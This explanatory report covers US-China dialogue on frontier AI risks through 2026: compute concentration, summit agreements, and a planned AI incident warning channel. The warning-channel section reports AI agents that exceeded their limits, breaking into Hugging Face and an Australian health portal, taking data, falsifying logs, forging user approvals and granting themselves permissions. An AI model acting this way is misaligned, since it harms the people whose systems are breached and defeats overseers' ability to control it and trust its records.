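# Bilateral and small-group dialogue between the leading AI powers

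## Who are the frontier AI powers, and what counts as dialogue between them?

Bilateral and small-group dialogue on AI means repeated talks between two governments, or among a few, about the risks of frontier AI. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A frontier AI power is a state where these models are made or whose companies make them, which today means chiefly the United States and China. Supporters say the talks could help rivals prevent accidents without waiting for a treaty that covers every country. Sceptics doubt that talking will change what rivals do, and excluded governments object that others are discussing risks that will also affect them.

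### How concentrated frontier AI is

Training and running frontier models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, whose combined processing capacity is called compute. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explained that customs records can show where the chips go because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the number of chips, about 18%, since Chinese companies rely more on weaker chips, partly because of US export controls.

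Other measures give somewhat different shares. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's May 2025 count of AI chip clusters put the United States at about three-quarters of their total performance and China at 15%. Such figures for China are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and little is public about China's computing infrastructure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' combined share at about 90%.

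The United States and China look much closer when one counts models. *Estados Unidos y China lideran la carrera por la IA* (El Periódico, 2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35. Of the twenty strongest language models in June 2026, ten were American, nine Chinese and one French. A tally like this gives every model equal weight and leaves out how many users each country's chips can serve. Compute is the better guide to who can carry out the next round of training.

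Whether any third country belongs in the group depends on the threshold used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its threshold from a California law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models. Outside estimates put both companies below that threshold in July 2026, though one large training run could put either country above it.

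### How far Chinese models trail American ones

American developers mostly keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the models. Most measures of the gap between the two countries therefore compare Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones, and leave out any strong Chinese model that stays closed.

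The most recent measure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), which uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. It counts how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Earlier Chinese models trailed by more at launch: Kimi K3 by 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, so China leads in open-weight models.

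The gap is wider in cybersecurity than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23. Epoch AI had put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. In the summer, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The lower end came from 70 short tasks and the upper end from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence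 because it ran few scenarios.

A lag of months can mean a large difference in what the models can do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the results of a joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 by the same institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 41 tasks, each built on a recent flaw in the V8 software engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models reached it in about twenty. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overrun, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the leading American models to 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to see their full capability, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance.

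These comparisons all use publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have had stronger models in private for some time. If so, the true American lead is longer. Even so, a dangerous capability in a public American model may well appear within a year in a Chinese model that anyone can download, so Washington has a reason to care how Chinese developers test their models before release. Beijing has its own reason to talk, since the most advanced models, and their failures, are American.

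### Who talks to whom

Bilateral dialogue has two parties. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments reached further agreements in 2026. Minilateral dialogue has three to about a dozen parties, chosen because they matter most to the problem. One example is the Hiroshima Process of the G7, a group of rich democracies, which began in 2023 and deals with the most advanced AI systems. China is not in the G7, so a small group can leave out one of the two states that matter most.

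Multilateral talks are open to all or most states, as at the United Nations, whose members adopted a Global Digital Compact with passages on AI in 2024. Scholars disagree about whether smaller groups also count as multilateral. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, the coordination of three or more states according to general principles of conduct, and counts the G7 as multilateral. He also cites a stricter view that multilateral practice has to be inclusive, which would make the G7 a minilateral club. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park is hard to classify as either, because the host chose whom to invite, but twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed its declaration.

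Dialogues also differ in who takes part. In official talks, or Track 1, serving officials speak for their governments, as they did in Geneva. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, bring together scientists, former officials and other experts who cannot commit their governments. One example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western computer scientists have met since 2023 and issued joint statements. If serving officials also attend, diplomats call the talks Track 1.5. Developers are hard to place in this scheme because they know the most about the models but have no authority to commit a state. Natorski argues that although many companies and campaigners now take part in AI diplomacy, states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text says and whether anyone carries it out.

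### What the parties commit to

Talks also differ in how much they require of the participants. An exchange of views requires the least, because each side only states its concerns. The 2024 Geneva meeting was of this kind and produced no joint statement.

A confidence-building measure goes further by lowering the risk that one side misreads the other, without limiting anyone's weapons or technology. The classic case is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. An agreed line for warnings about serious AI incidents would be a similar measure.

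Joint technical work requires the parties to share methods or test results, which reveals something about how each side works. The British and American test of Kimi K3 is an example, though it involved two allies examining a third country's model. Rivals who tested a model together would each have to worry about what the other learned from them.

Binding limits require the most from the parties. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted themselves to two missile-defence sites each. Such limits usually need verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is complying. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024 is a binding treaty on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not cap what developers may build. China did not take part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues report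 that the non-European states involved were Latin American countries and rich OECD members.

Governments that reach one level of dialogue may not move up to the next. Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and on a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, but the missile crisis had already given both governments reason to want each agreement. The order of events alone doesn't show that the first agreement helped produce the second.

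### Why start with so few

The best-known case for small groups is a 2009 *Foreign Policy* article on minilateralism by the Venezuelan writer Moisés Naím. Naím observed that large conferences on trade and climate kept failing, and proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a given problem, which he called the magic number. For climate change he put it at about twenty, since the twenty biggest polluters produced roughly three-quarters of emissions. He expected the excluded countries to protest, but argued that a deal among the few could stay open for others to join and that the alternative was usually no deal.

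Measured by compute, the number of countries needed for an effective agreement on frontier AI is close to two, but it depends on the problem. The United States and China have authority over nearly all the developers of the most capable models, and so over how those models are trained and tested. An agreement on chip supply would also have to include at least Taiwan, where the chips are packaged. Misuse of open-weight models is harder still to address, because people anywhere can misuse the weights once they are public. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore help mainly before release.

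The second argument rests on the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. A state that fears attack takes precautions. Its rival cannot be sure they are only precautions, so it responds in kind, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

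AI for cybersecurity comes close to meeting Jervis's second condition. The skills that let a model find and exploit a flaw also help a defender patch it, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that automated systems found, exploited and patched flaws in a two-year competition run by the Pentagon's research agency. It is less clear whether AI for cybersecurity meets the first condition. Well-funded defenders may gain from AI while poorer organisations fall behind, so attackers do not have the advantage everywhere.

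Public statements can worsen the dilemma too. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of China, "We have to stay ahead because if we get behind, nothing else matters," according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*. Bessent may have meant this defensively, but an official in Beijing has little reason to read it that way alongside his forecast that the United States will have 80% of the world's computing power and China 15%. Yi-Ling Liu, an author quoted in El Periódico, warned that talk of an existential race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

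Dialogue helps with a security dilemma because it lets each side explain what it is doing and why. It helps much less if the hostility is real. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. Americans who distrust Beijing can cite such a campaign as evidence that they have not misread its intentions. A relationship can involve both a security dilemma and real hostility, and then talks may reduce accidents while the spying goes on.

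### Levers, and what people claim for the talks

Governments come to these talks with levers, which are things one party can grant, withhold or threaten that change what another party does with frontier AI. Washington showed that it had one on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost a tool they used, and France's president warned that Europeans could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. Access to Fable returned on July 1. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could similarly restrict future generations of its own companies' models.

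Arguments about dialogue between the frontier AI powers rest on three claims. Supporters hold that it builds working relationships, so that when something goes wrong an official knows whom to call and has some grounds for believing the answer. Some add that it shows each government where pressure on the other would work, based on what the other asks for and what it will not discuss. These two benefits can conflict, because a negotiator who expects the other side to use every admission will make fewer of them. The third claim is that excluding other states carries risks. Schwab and colleagues describe the position of these states, which have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax.

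## What have the United States and China agreed in official talks?

Washington and Beijing have published no jointly signed text on AI. After a meeting, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout, and officials often add to it in interviews. If both readouts contain the same point, the two sides probably agreed on the wording beforehand. If only one contains it, or an official mentions it only on television, it is one government's account, and the other can later deny having agreed. This matters most for military AI, because only American officials have reported the broadest commitment so far.

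### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023, and agreed to start talks on AI. The White House wrote in its readout that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through government talks. Beijing listed a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the meeting's results. The South China Morning Post had reported a few days earlier that the two would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither government's readout contained such a pledge.

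The two governments took six months to arrange a meeting, which took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It included people from the Commerce Department, which runs export controls. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation of officials from the bodies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

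The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. American officials had told reporters beforehand that such restrictions were not up for negotiation, so the talks could not resolve China's main complaint. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both governments nevertheless called the meeting "constructive". Neither government published a list of the risks they had discussed.

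After Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two sides would hold a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, but they never did. 肖 (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two countries held no formal dialogue on AI in the two years after the first round in Geneva. This is hard to reconcile with Sun's (2026) argument in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that Geneva made AI a standing item in talks between the two governments.

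Neither government has fully explained in public why the Geneva talks did not lead to a second round. Disagreement over what to discuss was probably part of the reason, since Beijing had little reason to send officials back to talk about risks if Washington would not talk about chips. The timing was also bad. Americans elected a new president in November 2024, Biden left office in January 2025, and by that spring the two governments were raising tariffs on each other.

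### Lima and nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both governments wrote in their readouts that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both also wrote that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each side remains free to use AI in early-warning systems, intelligence analysis, or software that ranks a commander's options. A leader who had a few minutes to act and was shown an AI system's recommendation would still formally be in control. The United States, Britain and France had made similar public commitments in 2022, so the new element in Lima was China's commitment. Neither government described how the other might check compliance, and any real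 check would require access to nuclear command systems, which no state gives a rival.

Even so, the Lima statement is the firmest agreement in the record. The two governments disagreed about nearly everything else in AI, but they published the same sentence, and anyone can hold either of them to it.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC the first account of what they had agreed. According to Insider.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek report of the interview, Bessent said the two AI superpowers would start talking and would create a protocol on best practices to keep the most capable models from non-state actors. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, had alarmed officials in Washington and elsewhere that spring.

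Beijing confirmed only part of what Bessent had announced. On May 19, four days after the visit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* treated his answer as confirmation of Bessent's announcement, but Guo did not mention a protocol or non-state actors in the remarks that either outlet reported. Insider.gr wrote that the two governments had signed a protocol, but Bessent had described it as something they would create later.

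The two men also gave different reasons for talking. Bessent argued that China was willing to talk constructively because the United States was ahead, and doubted that the talks would have gone the same way if China had held the lead. Guo said that, as leading AI powers, the two countries share a duty to improve how the world governs the technology. Together, the two accounts establish only that the countries agreed to talk.

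### The first session, inside the trade talks

The AI talks began four months later, during the eighth round of trade talks between Chinese and American economic officials since 2025. That round took place in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, 2026, just before Xi's state visit. China's Ministry of Commerce said in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026) that the two sides had set up an AI dialogue within the trade mechanism, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, and had held its first session. They exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI, agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and planned to meet again before the end of November.

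Chinese officials called this the first dialogue, although Xu and Yang had used the same phrase for Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman as calling it, more precisely, the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. This wording does not present the meeting as the overdue second round of the Geneva talks. It also leaves open whether the diplomats who ran the 2024 meeting still have a role. A later section discusses what the choice of trade officials implies.

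Nobody has published how much of those four days the negotiators spent on AI. AI is the seventh of ten items in the ministry's explanation, after coal, investment and financial services, and its entry is one of the least detailed. For the farm trade working group created in the same round, the ministry named the agency in charge on each side, said regulators would take part, and listed market access and product regulation as topics. For AI, it named the two lead officials and gave the subject as "risks and benefits".

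### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. At the White House on the 24th, he told Trump that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. Trump spoke of decisions on "security, technology and super intelligence". His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

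The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday, September 25. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the passages on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on Saturday. The American and Chinese accounts are nearly identical on AI.

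| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
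| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention of any such agreement |

So much shared wording suggests that negotiators agreed on the substance line by line. These are the only commitments from 2026 that both governments have put in writing, and they are modest. They consist of further exchanges of views and a warning channel that the governments had so far only agreed to establish.

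The difference over the date is small. "By November" could strictly mean before the month began, but the commerce ministry's "before the end of November" fits both texts well enough.

The difference over the name is odder, because the American text presents the term as something the two leaders agreed on, but Beijing has not adopted it. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the official Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting what Trump said and the ordinary Chinese term for AI when reporting what Xi said. Officials on both sides seem to know that they mean the same technology. The American name can mislead others, since most researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, and a dialogue with that title sounds as if it were about the distant future. The American text doesn't define the term,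 and applies it to "the applicable emerging technologies".

The Chinese foreign ministry added, below its eight numbered points, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It did not connect the memorandum to AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

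### Bessent's agenda for the dialogue

On November 10, Bessent gave the fullest description yet of what the dialogue might do, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organisation in New York. He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

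Of these, only the channel is in the September texts. Sharing methods for testing models would be a real step beyond them, but Bessent described it as an American expectation, and no published Chinese statement mentions it. His emphasis had also changed since May, when he presented best practices as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The change may reflect what He Lifeng's team was willing to discuss in September. It may also mean that the American side was still deciding what it wanted.

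In the same speech, Bessent warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China. Within a week, on November 16, the Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes.

### Shenzhen, November 19

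Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during that year's APEC summit. According to 杨 and 王, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump named AI, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

The Chinese account lists both statements among the speaker's own remarks. A separate paragraph, which does not mention AI, covers what the two sides agreed, which was to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Xi's statement on human control is therefore a Chinese position that he put to Trump and had already stated in Washington. The account does not present it as a joint commitment.

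Trump described much more. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi both thought at least some minimal limits on AI would be good. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on sensible rules, as 何 reports. By November 20, back in Washington, he was telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules jointly, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

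Writing rules together would go further than anything either government has published. The Chinese readout refers to "communication and coordination", which could include drafting rules but does not require it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump had also used his visit to Shenzhen to reject global regulation of AI. He could reject global regulation and still write rules with China if he prefers a bilateral deal to a global one, but he has not said what a bilateral deal would contain.

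### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most far-reaching claim about Shenzhen. On November 20 he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (quoted at length in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the agreement was separate from the race for the best AI, in which he still wanted American companies to stay ahead.

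No written statement from either government contains this agreement, as VOA, the American government's own broadcaster, noted when it reported the interview. Centrum.cz's Czech report, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, compared Bessent's version with the Chinese one and found that Beijing had mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems. 何's list of the officials present includes nobody from either side's defence ministry. The two presidents could still have agreed on a principle, but the list suggests that nobody in the room was responsible for turning it into orders.

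Bessent also says at one point in the interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another applies the rule only to "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover only the start of a campaign. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word both governments accepted in Lima, because an officer who clicks to approve a list of targets is involved but may not have control.

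Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders in any army could come to rely on whatever AI recommends under wartime pressure. China's armed forces, he said, want AI so they can make decisions faster than an opponent, and a requirement to wait for a human would take away some of that speed. He also complained that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war.

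Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. Xi has often called for human control of AI, and having accepted the Lima sentence, he would have had little trouble agreeing to a broader version in conversation. But until Beijing repeats the broader version, there is no published text for Chinese officers to obey or American negotiators to cite. The Lima commitment covers fewer weapons but is stronger evidence of what China has accepted.

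### The second round

The only deadline in the September texts that outsiders can check is the next exchange in November. In the middle of the month, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed the date as November 27, but it named no official as the source. It said the two teams were preparing under the trade mechanism, meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and the list of participants.

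There appears to be no public record that the session took place. As of early December, neither government seems to have published a readout, and no outcome is known. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the session.

The silence stands out because other groups in the same trade framework were meeting and their talks were made public. The new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on November 13, and the commerce ministry announced it on the 19th, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The farm group met in Beijing on November 23 and 24, and the ministry described the talks the next day, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. The deadline for that group's first meeting was the end of the year. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy,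 told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and that both sides might want to begin with something that would show results.

Either government could also argue that the Shenzhen meeting was itself the November exchange. Bessent and He Lifeng both attended, the leaders discussed AI, and Bessent had promised in his speech that the meeting would advance the dialogue. This interpretation would fit the wording of the Chinese text but leave the technical work undone.

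The next scheduled occasion for talks is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on December 14 and 15, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They will have to divide their attention between AI and trade, because the two governments still have to complete tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

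### What remains undefined

Neither government has publicly explained which incidents would justify using the warning channel, or how much each side would have to tell the other. Berkowitz (2026) noted both gaps the day after the summit, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Qualifying incidents could include a model escaping its developer's control, a cyberattack using a stolen model, or a failure in a military system, and each would involve different agencies.

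The dialogue has two known lead officials but no published list of members. It is unclear whether the people who test models for each government will attend, whether developers will take part, or whether military AI belongs in the dialogue. The planned memorandum between the two militaries might be a better place for military AI, but nobody has published a draft or said whether the memorandum will cover AI.

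TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding on human control would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The status of the older Lima promise on nuclear weapons is also uncertain, since neither the Chinese list from September nor the Chinese readout from Shenzhen repeats it. Beijing has not withdrawn it, and Bessent's broader formula would presumably include it, but the Trump administration has been negotiating afresh instead of building on what the Biden administration left. The Geneva dialogue did not outlast the administration that began it, and nothing the two governments have published so far would oblige Trump's successor to continue the current talks.

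## How would a warning channel for AI incidents work?

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 would have to carry warnings quickly between governments that distrust each other. A developer would first have to notice that a model had done something dangerous and tell its own government. Officials there would decide whether the event was serious enough to mention to the other country, and an authorized office would send the warning. The receiving government would then confirm that the message was genuine, reply and act. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the steps before a warning is sent are just as likely to fail as the hotline itself, which has received most of the public discussion.

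### The incidents that made the idea urgent

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a safety exercise with autonomous agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, by the Chinese technology writer 王智远 (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents took part between July 8 and 13, built a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages to coordinate, and that those that reached the internet took private data from Hugging Face's servers.

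A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal holding health insurance data. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so neither intrusion set off an international crisis. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might have found the intruder on their own during those three months and had to guess who sent it.

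In the third case, people using AI made a mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified intercepts and open-source material, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

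Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials rechecked the intelligence shortly before the operation was due to begin and found the error. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the account rests on anonymous sources.

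王智远 argues that the ship case led to the channel, because CNN published the story on September 18 and the negotiators met two days later. He concedes that neither government has connected the two. Ruhl (2024) had already proposed such a line more than two years earlier in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*.

A channel used only for warnings would not have helped with the ship, because American officers believed the report until the last moment and so had nothing to warn Beijing about. They could have used a line to ask what the ship was carrying, but Washington might not have believed the answer, and if the report had been true, the question would have alerted the crew.

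### Noticing an incident and reporting it at home

Developers are best placed to monitor their own models while the models run on their computers. They can record what an agent does and shut it down. But an agent that falsifies logs, as OpenAI's did, can delay discovery, and a developer that has released a model's weights cannot see what other people do with it. In either case, the victim may be the first to notice a problem.

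VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as saying that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each country has part of such a system.

The main US duty to report AI incidents comes from a state law, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It gives developers of frontier models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's monitoring counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe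 and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The Australian breach may well have fallen outside this definition, since no injuries were reported. When a developer files a report, the state office can pass it to the federal government but does not have to.

Federal duties are weaker. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. An auditor might discover an undisclosed incident,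 but none of these deadlines requires companies to report incidents to the government.

China requires much faster reporting, but its rules are meant for a different problem. Since November 2025 the country's internet regulator has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. The duty falls mainly on whoever runs the damaged network. It is less clear what a Chinese developer must report if its AI agent damages someone else's network.

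In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed filling the American gap. Her plan, so far only a proposal, would combine a secure line to Beijing with mandatory safety standards, independent testing and reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. Including them all makes sense, because a hotline is of little use to an official who has not heard about the incident.

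### Deciding what deserves a warning

In September, the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). Experts have suggested several more precise thresholds, which would lead to different decisions about the same incident.

Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally knocking a hospital offline. The Hugging Face intrusion would easily meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because although the agents took data, there is no report that they stopped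 anyone's work.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. When an incident involves nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, she wants communication to reach both countries' leaders quickly. Her approach suggests two levels, with technical staff handling most incidents and leaders hearing immediately about a few.

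If the threshold is too low, the office will get more reports than it can handle. 王智远 cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control between February and August 9, including 306 in July alone. Most did no material damage, such as those in which agents forged a user's approval or gave themselves extra permissions. Such cases don't justify an urgent call to an official in Beijing. But if the threshold is too high, officials will hesitate over the unclear early signs of a serious incident, when a warning would help most.

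It is also unclear who would decide what counts as an incident. 王智远 reports that Beijing insists on reciprocity and worries that Washington will write the definition alone. In that case, he argues, Washington could use the line to pressure Beijing at any time. Letting each government judge its own incidents would meet this objection, but both could then keep quiet about embarrassing ones. A short agreed list of events that always require a warning, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid, would limit that freedom. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has already proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare from autonomous attacks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

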